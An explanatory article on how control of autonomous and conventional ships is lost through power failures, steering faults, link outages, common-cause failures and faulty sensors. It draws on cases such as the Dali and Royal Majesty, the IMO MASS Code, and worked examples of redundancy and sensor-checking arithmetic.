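# How operators lose control of autonomous ships: malfunction, damaged sensors, corrupted files, programming flaws and security breaches

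## What steers an autonomous ship, and what it means to lose control of it

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions without human action. Those functions include keeping a lookout, avoiding other ships, steering and running the engine. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for world shipping, calls such vessels maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) and counts remotely operated ships among them. In *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), the Nippon Foundation attributed the autonomous ship programme it began in 2020 to Japan's shortage of crews and to accidents caused by human error.

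Matthew Scherer's law journal article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) lists several ways people might lose control of an autonomous machine: a malfunction, such as a corrupted file or physical damage to input equipment; a security breach; the speed of computers, which may act before a person has time to respond; and flawed programming. Scherer found flawed programming the most interesting, because the loss of control may then be the unintended result of a deliberate design choice. He was writing about machines in general and gave no examples involving ships, but he claimed that such failures could endanger the public on a far larger scale than human behaviour alone.

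He also distinguished two degrees of lost control: *local*, where the people legally responsible for operating and supervising the machine can no longer control it, and *general*, where no human can.

In an example of a local loss, an intruder breaks into a remote operations centre, the place, usually on shore, from which people monitor or control one or more ships. The intruder locks out the staff and sends a ship a new course, so the ship is still under human control, but by an unauthorised person. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* addresses this case by calling for a separate mechanism that can cut off a compromised centre. In an example of a general loss, a ship with nobody aboard has lost its link to shore, and its software keeps steering by a false position. Neither the staff ashore nor an intruder can then control the ship.

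Scherer considered a general loss of control obviously the more dangerous kind, but added that it need not do much harm if the machine's objectives match the public's. At sea the ranking is less clear. A ship that has lost its link but keeps to its lane and gives way properly may be harmless for hours, whereas an intruder who has taken control may be trying to cause a collision. The distinction is more useful for identifying who can still intervene.

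### The control loop

Under the MASS Code, control consists of four actions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. On an autonomous ship, the software and equipment that do this for steering make up the autonomous navigation system. It starts from a voyage plan that a human master has approved, then repeats the four actions with new readings until the ship arrives.

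Conventional ships carry most of the instruments that an autonomous ship uses. Receivers for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, supply the ship's position and the exact time. A gyrocompass uses the Earth's rotation to find true north, and so shows which way the bow points. Radar measures the distance and bearing of ships, buoys and coastline by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes, and it works even if they transmit no signals themselves.

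The automatic identification system (AIS) relies on each ship to broadcast its identity, position, course and speed by radio, and nearby receivers accept these reports without verifying them. In May 2026 the IMO (2026) approved an alternative, the VHF data exchange system, which adds authentication to make reports harder to fake. The rules for it should enter into force in January 2028. The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows the ship's position on official digital charts, and machine-readable chart data let the navigation software identify where the water is too shallow.

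A satellite link carries readings, pictures and alarms from the ship to shore and brings orders back. People in the remote operations centre watch the ship and can take over some or all of its functions.

In a hypothetical case, an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots. A ferry is 2 nautical miles to the north and 1.5 to the east of it, heading west at 9 knots. Both gaps will close in ten minutes, so the two will collide if neither changes course or speed. The ferry is coming from the right, so the ship has to give way under the international collision regulations of 1972 (COLREG). The software plans a right turn that will take the ship behind the ferry's stern, checks the new track against the chart, and sends orders to the rudder and the engine. It then uses the next sensor readings to check whether the turn is working.

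If the ship's GNSS receiver places the ship half a nautical mile too far west, the radar data still point to a collision, because radar measures the distance to the ferry directly. The AIS message, however, gives the ferry's position on the globe, and the software has to subtract the ship's own position to work out where the ferry is relative to the ship. Using the wrong position, it calculates that the ferry is 2 miles to the east and that the two vessels will pass 0.4 nautical miles apart. The software then chooses between the two results using a rule that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

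The table marks where each of Scherer's mechanisms can strike.

| Step in the loop | What does the work | How people can lose control here |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | GNSS, gyrocompass, radar, AIS, cameras, stored charts | Damage blinds a sensor; a corrupted file misplaces a shoal; an attacker transmits a false position |
| Working out the situation | Navigation software | A programming flaw merges two ships into one, or trusts the wrong instrument |
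| Deciding what to do | Navigation software and the voyage plan | A programming flaw produces a bad manoeuvre; an intruder alters the route |
| Carrying it out | Autopilot, rudder, engine, electrical supply | A malfunction cuts the power or jams the rudder |
| Watching and overriding | Crew aboard, or operators ashore using the link | The link fails; an intruder takes over the centre; the software acts before anyone has grasped the situation |

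The rows are not fully independent. On an ordinary ship, the GNSS receiver supplies the position shown on the ECDIS screen and broadcast over AIS, so one bad signal makes both wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up.

Scherer's point about the speed of computers applies differently to ships. Share-trading software can do its damage in less time than a person takes to read a number, but ships are slow, and the ferry in the example leaves ten minutes. The supervisor may still lack an up-to-date picture. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF has worked on a system for supervising several ships from one shore bridge. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, published in June 2026, the crew's screens normally show only the most critical information, and they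 switch to a full view of one ship when it runs into difficulty. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility. Whoever steps in has to catch up with software that has been tracking the ferry continuously. The MASS Code accordingly asks that operators get "ample time and sufficient information" before they assume control, which may be hard to provide ten minutes from a collision.

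### Crew aboard, remote operation and full autonomy

People use "autonomous ship" for at least three arrangements, which differ in who can act when the software fails. In the first, software steers, but a crew aboard can take over the steering. In the second, remote operation, people steer or supervise from outside the ship, which may have nobody on it. In the third, full autonomy in the strict sense, the ship finds its own way without anyone steering it, either aboard or remotely.

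The MASS Code considers each of a ship's functions separately rather than assigning the whole ship a level of automation. A ship may steer itself while engineers ashore run the machinery, and it may change its mode of operation from one phase of a voyage to the next. A ship counts as a MASS only if its automation supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do in controlling it. Japan's programme instead borrows a scale from the car industry and describes its ships as equivalent to "Level 4", which the Nippon Foundation explains as automated operation without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions.

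Even a regulator's label can mislead about whether a ship steers itself or is operated from shore, a difference that matters a good deal if the link to shore fails. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency called the 24-metre survey vessel Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous" in *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Its owner, the Norwegian company Reach Subsea, had announced a permit to run it "entirely through remote operations" in *Reach Remote 1* (2025).

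Whether full autonomy is possible under the new rules is disputed. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Shani Friedman (2026) saw a contradiction in a late draft of the rules, which defined autonomous functions as ones that run without human intervention but required human oversight of them. Friedman doubted that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice, and also pointed to the draft's requirement for minimum manning on board.

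The adopted text resolves the second worry, since remote operators can count towards the minimum. The first worry has some merit, because under the MASS Code the people in charge should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Still, the definition covers systems that determine their own actions "under specified conditions", and software can meet it while somebody stands by. The rules do leave out a cargo ship that nobody oversees.

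### What is sailing in late 2026

Four Japanese ships with autonomous navigation systems have gone into commercial service. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto, 65 metres long, has carried passengers between Shin-Okayama and the island of Shodoshima since December 2025. The 134.9-metre container ship Genbu followed on 30 January 2026, on a route from Kobe to Tokyo with stops at Osaka, Nagoya, Shimizu and Yokohama. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reported that the roll-on/roll-off ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the small container ship Mikage both passed government inspection in March. Hokuren Maru No. 2 perhaps has the hardest job, because its round trip of about 1,600 kilometres between Hitachi and Kushiro passes through thick fog and fishing fleets. The foundation notes that only Genbu was a new ship, and that shipyards fitted the equipment to the other three later.

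The Nippon Foundation says the aim on Genbu is to lighten the crew's workload, which implies that the ship still has a crew. Before the ship could operate as a MASS, tests had to confirm that its sensors and collision-avoidance route planner worked properly. Two shore centres support the ships by monitoring engines and planning routes. One is mobile so that staff can tow it to safety in a natural disaster.

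Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, first planned to finish a two-year trial of autonomous operation by the end of 2024, but later expected to be only close to finishing by early 2026. When Yara made that later estimate, the ship could sail to its quay and dock by itself, but the crew still moored it by hand. Kongsberg, which supplied much of the technology, reported that the crew had shrunk from five to three and would fall to two once the technician moved ashore. Norwegian law required people on the bridge throughout. Operators at a centre in Horten monitor Yara Birkeland and two other cargo ships, Marit and Therese, and can steer Yara Birkeland remotely if necessary.

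Marit is an all-electric ship designed to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard. SINTEF reported that it still carried two people in June 2026 while it waited for final approval. SINTEF also described three ships that sail without a chief engineer on board because one engineer in a remote operations centre looks after all three. The companies want to bring the navigator ashore next and then the captain, with a separate approval for each step.

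Reach Remote 1 already works with nobody aboard. Norway's maritime authority cleared it in October 2025 to sail without a support vessel, and by May 2026 the ship was inspecting gas installations between Britain and Norway. OE Digital, in *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations*, reported that jobs for the oil company Equinor would fill most of the ship's capacity in the second and third quarters of 2026.

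Big ocean-going ships are further behind. In June 2026 a shipowner, a shipyard, a software company and the classification society ABS (a body that certifies ships as safe) agreed to study leaving the bridge empty on one of the owner's very large ore carriers. The crew on watch would leave the bridge only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). In *Autonomy Offshore* (2026), Alisa Reiner expects crewless ocean cargo ships in the longer term and identifies small survey and inspection craft as the nearer market.

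So the cargo ships that steer themselves still have people aboard, and the best-documented ship without people has operators steering it from land. This difference matters for Scherer's two degrees of losing control. Everyone could lose control of Genbu only if its crew were also unable to act, for instance because of a blackout or a jammed rudder. If Reach Remote 1 loses its link to land, no human controls it, and what it does next depends on its programming. It is also a small survey vessel, so it would carry less mass into a collision than a cargo ship would.

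### The MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, so governments may try it out but need not apply it. Its general standard is that an autonomous or remotely operated ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be.

The Code covers fewer ships than its name suggests. It applies to cargo ships under the first chapter of the international convention on safety at sea (SOLAS), and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage. Governments can extend it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. This excludes Olympia Dream Seto and would exclude a vessel like the one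 described in The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, which the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the defence company Anduril demonstrated for the US Navy.

That chapter of SOLAS also generally applies only to international voyages, so coastal ships such as Genbu depend on national rules. Japan wrote its own inspection standards for these ships. After the classification society DNV surveyed Reach Remote 1, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepted a Norwegian certificate for the vessel that was based on older IMO guidelines for unconventional designs. The new Code's approval process builds on the same guidelines.

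The IMO expects to adopt a binding version of the Code by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The committee planned to start work at its December 2026 session on an "experience-building phase", in which governments will report how the voluntary Code performs. Drafting of the mandatory text follows in 2028.

Under the voluntary MASS Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, in every mode of operation, and who should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but if anyone is on board, the master should be on board too. A voyage may have several masters, but only one at a time.

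Under this rule, control is local in Scherer's sense when it belongs to the master or to the crew and operators who work under the master. The rule cannot ensure that the master's orders get through, and a master in a shore centre remains responsible for a ship that has stopped responding. Handovers are another weak point because, for a moment, both people or neither may believe they control the ship. When command passes from one centre to another, the incoming master should therefore have time to learn about the ship and its situation first, and only one location should be able to give the ship orders.

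## Loss of power, steering or the link to shore

Navigation software can work out the right course and still lose control of the ship, because its commands take effect only through pumps, a rudder and a propeller. Large cargo ships usually have one main engine, one propeller and one rudder. This design saves fuel but provides little backup, and even a diesel engine needs electricity for the pumps that supply its oil and cooling water. A power cut can therefore disable the steering at once and stop the engine a few seconds later. The best-documented cases come from conventional ships, but the same machinery failures can happen on autonomous ones.

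### The Dali

The container ship Dali, 300 metres long and displacing 112,000 tonnes, left its berth in Baltimore shortly after 12:30 a.m. on 26 March 2024 with 21 crew and two pilots aboard. Less than an hour later it hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and much of the bridge fell into the river. Six of the eight people working on the bridge died. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the accident to one loose wire.

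Two diesel generators fed the ship's high-voltage switchboard. From there, current passed through a transformer to a low-voltage switchboard, which powered the lights, the pumps that move the rudder and the pumps that cool the main engine. The loose wire was in the control circuit for a breaker on the way to the transformer. Whoever fitted the wire had put its label over the collar at the tip, which made the tip too thick to go all the way into its socket. At 1:25 a.m. the wire lost contact and the breaker opened. The low-voltage switchboard lost power, although both generators were still running. The ship was making 8.9 knots, and its bow was 975 metres from the bridge.

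The table follows the NTSB's timeline from that moment.

| Seconds after the first blackout | What happened | Steering pumps with power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The wire loses contact, and low-voltage power fails | 0 of 3 |
| 8 | The main engine shuts down and stays off | 0 of 3 |
| 58 | The electrician closes the breakers by hand, and low-voltage power returns | 2 of 3 |
| 70 | The emergency generator connects | 3 of 3 |
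| 124 | Both running generators drop out for lack of fuel: second blackout | 1 of 3 |
| 127 | The standby generator restores high-voltage power only | 1 of 3 |
| 156 | The electrician closes a second set of breakers, and low-voltage power returns | 3 of 3 |
| 176 | An engineer restarts the generators' fuel pump by hand | 3 of 3 |
| 222 | The anchor drops | 3 of 3 |
| 249 | The ship hits the bridge at 6.4 knots | 3 of 3 |

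The Dali thus had power to all its steering pumps when it hit the bridge, but the rudder had too little effect because the propeller was no longer pushing water past it. The propeller had stopped because the engine's control system shut the engine down, as a safety measure, when it detected low cooling-water pressure. The crew could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm, but the NTSB thought it unrealistic to expect this in a blackout with many alarms sounding.

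The shutdown feature protected the engine but endangered the ship. The Dali had it because the first owner wanted the engine to meet the rules of a classification society that required such a feature. A later owner chose a society that did not require it, and the shipbuilder then made the shutdown cancellable but did not remove it. Without the feature, the engine would have kept turning slowly until its fuel ran out or the second blackout came. The feature is also an example of the deliberate design choices with unintended results that interest Scherer, though the Dali was not designed to be autonomous.

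The second blackout had a different cause. Both running generators got their fuel from a single pump designed for flushing out pipes during maintenance. The pump stopped in the first blackout and could not restart by itself. The generators ran for two more minutes before the fuel pressure fell too low. The ship had proper supply pumps that would have restarted automatically, but the crew had not used them for at least seven months. They believed those pumps and their pipes held fuel that broke emissions rules in some areas, and perhaps bacteria, and that cleaning everything would take days.

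People on the bridge did not immediately know which systems had failed. When the senior pilot asked whether the ship still had steering, the second mate and the helmsman said it did, although none of the three steering pumps had power. Forty-seven seconds into the blackout, the helmsman had the wheel turned fully left, but the bow was swinging right. The pilots later ordered the bow thruster, a propeller near the front that pushes the ship sideways, but its pumps had shut down in the first blackout. The crewman at the anchor could not open its brake at first, and got the anchor down only 27 seconds before the collision.

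Even so, the NTSB judged that the engineers had restored power promptly but that the ship was too close to the bridge to avoid it. The most useful human action may have been the senior pilot's call to a dispatcher, 59 seconds after the first blackout, asking for the bridge to be closed. Police stopped the traffic 48 seconds before the ship struck, but nobody warned the road workers in time.

An autonomous ship would probably have done better in some respects. Software could have cancelled the engine shutdown within six seconds, if its designers had decided in advance that avoiding a collision was worth a damaged engine. The Dali's power management system brought the standby generator into use three seconds after the second blackout, but the low-voltage side stayed without power for another 29 seconds, until the electrician restored it, because the crew had left its breakers in manual mode.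 The NTSB calculated that automatic mode would have cut the first blackout from 58 seconds to 10, but it would not have prevented either blackout or kept the main engine running.

A ship without a crew has no one to walk down two decks and restart a pump or to free an anchor brake, so its designers would have to make both possible by remote control. It would also have no one aboard to replace the proper fuel pumps with an unsuitable one, though maintenance workers could still do so in port. Supervision from land did not catch this substitution on the Dali. The ship's operator, Synergy, received live equipment data by satellite, and its technical staff spoke to the crew at least daily. But neither they nor the manager who regularly inspected the ship knew how the crew were supplying fuel to the generators.

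A wrong setting also contributed to a blackout on the tanker Gaschem Homer in Brisbane on 15 March 2025. The ship lost electrical power, propulsion and steering while turning towards the port entrance. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *Loss of propulsion of Gaschem Homer* (2025) that the crew had forgotten to switch two of the three generators to automatic before departure. Nobody was hurt. The crew restored power in about two minutes, and the Dali's crew had also once restored power within two minutes.

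### Matthew Flinders III

More time does not always help. On the night of 23 July 2025, the small cargo ship Matthew Flinders III lost its steering in the Bass Strait, off Tasmania. Its crew of five took eight and a half hours to repair it, even though they had a working backup throughout, according to the ATSB's *Steering failure involving Matthew Flinders III* (2026).

The autopilot compared the rudder angle it had set with the angle a sensor reported, and moved the rudders until the two matched. Three small screws held the arm that connected this sensor to a rudder. When they came loose, the arm slipped and the reported angle stopped changing, so the autopilot kept turning the rudders to the left until they could go no further. Hand steering from the ordinary controls relied on the same sensor, so it failed as well.

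The backup was a set of toggle switches that moved the rudders directly, without the sensor. The rest of the ATSB's analysis makes clear that this system was available, although one line in the findings lists it as having failed. Someone had to activate it in the engine room before anyone on the bridge could use it. The engineer did so and remembered telling the bridge, but the master did not remember hearing this and never tried the switches.

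The master had about 40 years at sea but only six months with the company. Nobody had explained the toggle on the central console to the master, and none of the toggles had labels. No simple instructions were posted on the bridge, although the regulations required them. The last emergency steering drill had taken place before the master joined, with the ship tied up in port. The master, the operations manager and the company's director all thought "emergency steering" meant a spare hydraulic pump. That pump could supply backup power to move the rudders, but it could not correct a false sensor reading.

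The crew disconnected the steering gear and pulled the rudders straight with a chain hoist, which took until almost one in the morning. The master then steered roughly by running the two propellers at different speeds. This kept the ship away from the coast, but the ship could not hold a steady course in the swell. At about 8:15 the engineer checked the sensor, and a change in the autopilot's reading led the crew to the loose screws.

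The people aboard therefore failed to switch to the backup, which would have been easy, but managed to rig a chain hoist, which was much harder. In *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, Rajabally and Wylie of the consultancy BMT point out that conventional systems typically leave unforeseen problems to human operators, who adapt whatever equipment they have. Autonomous ships can rely less on this kind of improvisation, so their designers must foresee more of the problems. Software could not have rigged the hoist, but it could have switched to the backup without needing emergency drills if somebody had programmed it to recognise the fault. The fault was detectable because the rudder indicators on the bridge used a second, independent sensor and correctly showed the rudders hard over.

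### The Mayflower

A mechanical fault stopped the Mayflower Autonomous Ship during an Atlantic crossing with nobody aboard. The marine research organisation ProMare and the computer company IBM built the 15-metre, five-ton vessel to cross the ocean using solar panels and a generator. It left England on 15 June 2021 and covered 450 nautical miles in three days. Then, according to IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021), a metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust broke. In bad weather, the solar panels could not produce enough power for the ship to continue.

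The team on shore diagnosed a probable generator fault but could not repair it remotely. They ordered the ship to turn back, and it sailed for another 30 hours before its speed fell to about 3 knots. It then stayed where it was to save power for its cameras and communications until a support boat collected it. IBM, an interested party, reported that the navigation software had performed well throughout. The team also sent the ship software updates during the recovery.

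The Mayflower Autonomous Ship began its second attempt to cross the Atlantic in late April 2022. On 6 May a switch associated with the generator failed, and the ship diverted to the Azores. The part was "not critical to the autonomous systems", according to an earlier report in The Maritime Executive, but its failure delayed the voyage by two weeks. The ship left again on 20 May. Little more than a week later, a fault developed in the circuit that charged the generator's starter batteries, as The Maritime Executive reported in *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts After Second Mechanical Failure* (2022). On 30 May the team also had to change to the backup navigation computer. They sent the ship to Halifax, Canada, where it arrived on 5 June, according to New Atlas' *Mayflower autonomous ship successfully crosses the Atlantic*.

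The team's orders still reached the Mayflower after each of these faults, but in 2021 the ship no longer had the power to carry them out. No one could make it sail home, so in that limited sense no human had control of it. This did little harm because the ship was small and in open ocean. A crew member with a spare coupling might have saved the first voyage, although it is hard to say whether anyone could have fitted one in rough seas.

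### The link as a component that fails

Operators ashore depend on the communication link to control the ship. The link can deliver messages late, carry too little data, drop out for seconds or minutes, or fail completely when the provider's network goes down.

Experiments on other machines give some idea of how delay affects remote control. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) simulated driving a car remotely from camera images. As the delay increased, the car began failing to complete its routes before the successful runs showed extreme deviations from the intended path. Someone monitoring only how closely the car followed its path could therefore miss the approaching loss of control. Delaying the driving commands as well as the images worsened performance.

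Lost messages affect remote control differently from late ones. In simulated trials with a remotely controlled robot handling oranges, *TEAR* (2026) found that delay mostly slowed successful attempts. Moderate loss of data packets had little effect on the success rate, but severe loss reduced it. Missing updates could leave the robot acting on old or incomplete commands.

These results probably overstate the problem for a ship in open water. A ship at 10 knots moves about 5 metres a second, while a car at 100 kilometres an hour moves 28. A one-second delay matters little when the next ship is miles away, but it matters more when an operator is bringing a ship alongside a quay. The effects of a late order are also hard to correct quickly, because a heavy ship responds slowly.

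Low capacity is harder to dismiss as a risk, because operators need more data when something goes wrong. The US Navy ran into this limit in April 2025, during tests of uncrewed boats and flying drones in California. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by MarineLink, reports that the satellite internet service Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several vehicles used so much data. A Navy safety report also attributed the trouble to problems with radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

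Connections dropped in and out during another series of Navy tests that summer, for reasons that were not immediately clear. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed Navy boats drifting off California, and their operators could not resume the test for almost an hour. Reuters based its account on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter; neither the Navy nor Starlink's owner, SpaceX, answered its questions.

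This comes close to a general loss of control, although someone in a nearby boat could presumably have climbed aboard. Stopping when the link is lost may well be right in an empty test area, but it is less attractive in a busy shipping lane. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of such a cheap and widely available service outweighed the risk of an outage. That is a reasonable judgement for small military boats, but it leaves open what a cargo ship near a bridge should rely on.

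Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, as Futurism's *Hefty Payload* noted. The remaining 0.1% would amount to almost nine hours a year, but an average doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Losing the link for a minute and a half each day might hardly affect a ship on the open sea, but if the downtime came as a few outages of an hour or more, a ship could travel 10 nautical miles during each without anyone ashore knowing what it was doing.

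### What a second generator buys

The usual protection against a part failing is to install a second one, but this helps less if both can fail for the same reason.

Suppose a ship has two generators, either of which can supply all the power it needs, and each fails once in 1,000 voyages. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same voyage is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both. This shared cause occurs once in 20,000 voyages, because 5% of 1/1,000 is 1/20,000. Adding the small chance of two separate failures brings the total to about one in 19,600, roughly 51 times the figure for independent generators.

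Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, written β. If p is the chance that one generator fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. When p is one in 1,000, the first term is much larger even when β is small.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at SINTEF tried to measure β instead of relying on expert judgement. They searched about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for parts of the same kind that had failed for the same reason within a limited time. From these records, they suggested values of 11% to 20% for the equipment they examined, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook.

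| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both generators fail on a voyage | Compared with independent generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 time |
| 5% | about 1 in 19,600 | 51 times |
| 15% | about 1 in 6,600 | 151 times |
| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 | 201 times |

Hauge and colleagues studied valves, detectors and similar safety equipment, not ships' generators, and some installations had far more shared failures than others. The higher rows therefore illustrate what happens if the usual assumption is too optimistic, and are not estimates of the risk on any real ship.

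A third generator hardly reduces the risk of losing all power if the shared cause disables all three. At a β of 5%, it lowers that risk from about one in 19,600 to one in 20,000. Halving β almost halves the risk. It may therefore be better to spend money on separate fuel supplies for two generators than on a third generator that shares their supply.

The Dali had four generators, two transformers and three steering pumps. Yet a fault with one wire cut the power to all three pumps, and the two generators in use depended on one fuel pump. Redundancy also failed on the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,374 people aboard. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) found in *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) that every generator in operation had too little lubricating oil for such rough seas.

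Cruise Industry News' *Viking Sky Report* (2019), which covered the preliminary findings, put the oil level at 28% to 40% of capacity, against the manufacturer's recommended 68% to 70%. The engines shut down within 19 minutes of each other. A fourth generator had been out of service when the ship left port, so there was no standby. The crew had practised for blackouts, but never for one without a standby generator, and they took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working again. By then the ship had come within about its own length of the rocks. More engines would have helped little if they had the same oil tanks and the same low oil levels.

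The same arithmetic applies to the link to shore. Two terminals that use the same satellite network will both fail in a global outage like the one in August 2025. If a ship uses two networks that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it should lose both for about half a minute a year. If 5% of each network's downtime comes from failures that hit both at once, that rises to about 27 minutes a year.

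A fault in the ship's electrical supply can cause more than one of these losses. The Dali's emergency generator, which was supposed to power the navigation and communication equipment after a blackout, took 70 seconds to connect, although international rules allow only 45. If the ship had been operated remotely, and all its links to the operator had relied on that generator with no batteries, the operator would have lost contact for the first 70 of the 249 seconds before the collision.

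## Damaged or missing sensors

When a sensor stops sending data, software can sound an alarm and switch to another instrument. Wrong but plausible readings trigger neither response. The loose rudder sensor on the Matthew Flinders III gave such readings, but the crew could see the ship turning. When the false reading is the ship's position, the crew may not notice for a day or more.

### The Royal Majesty

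The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston on 9 June 1995. At 10:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The officers on watch thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the deep-water lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the cable of the ship's GPS antenna.

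The antenna cable lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, it pulled away from the antenna. The satellite position came back briefly, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate didn't account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew to 17 miles in about 34 hours, an average of half a knot, which was too slow for anyone to feel.

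The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also changed a marker in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid", and it closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the marker. The company expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to check the marker. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to report that such a receiver had switched to dead reckoning. If the receiver had stopped transmitting, the autopilot would have changed to its own estimate and shown this on all its displays. Because the receiver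 kept transmitting in its backup mode, the displays showed no such change, and the NTSB called the failure "silent".

As another safeguard, the autopilot continuously made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from it. But both estimates now used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they were practically identical and the alarm did not sound. The officers had learned to rely on that alarm because, on earlier voyages, interference with the satellite signals had usually made the position jump about and set it off.

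The ship had a second receiver, which used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. It was correct when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The autopilot could take positions from only one receiver at a time and could not compare the two. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied it from the GPS receiver, so the plot always agreed with the display. The chief officer testified to comparing the receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and finding their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because a steady drift would have put them about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

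The officers missed several other signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the lane, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. The depth alarm was still set to zero, its harbour setting. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

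When the ship suddenly veered at about 10:20 p.m., the second officer switched to manual steering and it worked, so the officers could have redirected the ship at any point in the voyage. By Scherer's definition, they had not lost control of it, but they no longer knew where it was, and the result was much the same as if they had lost control. Operators ashore would find it harder to notice such an error because they would have no lookouts to report strange lights. Software could have compared the two receivers every second, whereas a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in it, as STN Atlas's own manual warned.

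### Checking sensors against one another

Navigation software usually tests a new reading against a prediction. From the ship's last position, speed and heading, it calculates where the ship should be now. The difference between the measured position and the predicted one is called the innovation:

innovation = measured position − predicted position

A difference of 100 metres may be alarming or quite normal, depending on how accurate the instruments are. The software therefore squares the innovation and divides it by S, the variance it would expect if everything were working:

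test value = innovation² / S

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error. If the errors in the prediction and the measurement are independent, S is the sum of their variances. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 metres for the prediction and 40 metres for the receiver. Then S is 900 + 1,600 = 2,500 square metres, and the standard deviation of the innovation is 50 metres.

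Now the receiver reports a position 500 metres east of the predicted one. The test value is 500² / 2,500 = 100. If the instruments are working properly and their errors follow a bell curve, the value exceeds 10.8 only about once in 1,000 checks. Because 100 is far above that limit, the software rejects the reading, continues with its prediction and alerts the operator.

| Gap between measured and predicted position | Test value | Result with a limit of 10.8 |
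|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1 | Accept |
| 150 metres | 9 | Accept |
| 200 metres | 16 | Reject |
| 500 metres | 100 | Reject |

This example tests only the east–west position. Real systems usually test both coordinates together, which requires a matrix instead of a single variance and a limit of about 13.8 for the same rate of false alarms.

A lower limit catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. If the software checks once a second and one check in 1,000 fails by chance, a healthy receiver causes a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A limit of 25 would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 days, but errors of up to 250 metres could pass. Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring several failed checks in a row, but this delays the response to a real fault.

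The test is good at catching jumps but not slow errors. Each time the software accepts a reading, it adjusts its next prediction towards that reading. A false position that drifts at half a knot moves only about 26 centimetres between checks, so the prediction can follow it indefinitely. An attacker who sends false signals to a healthy receiver can exploit this by moving the false position gradually.

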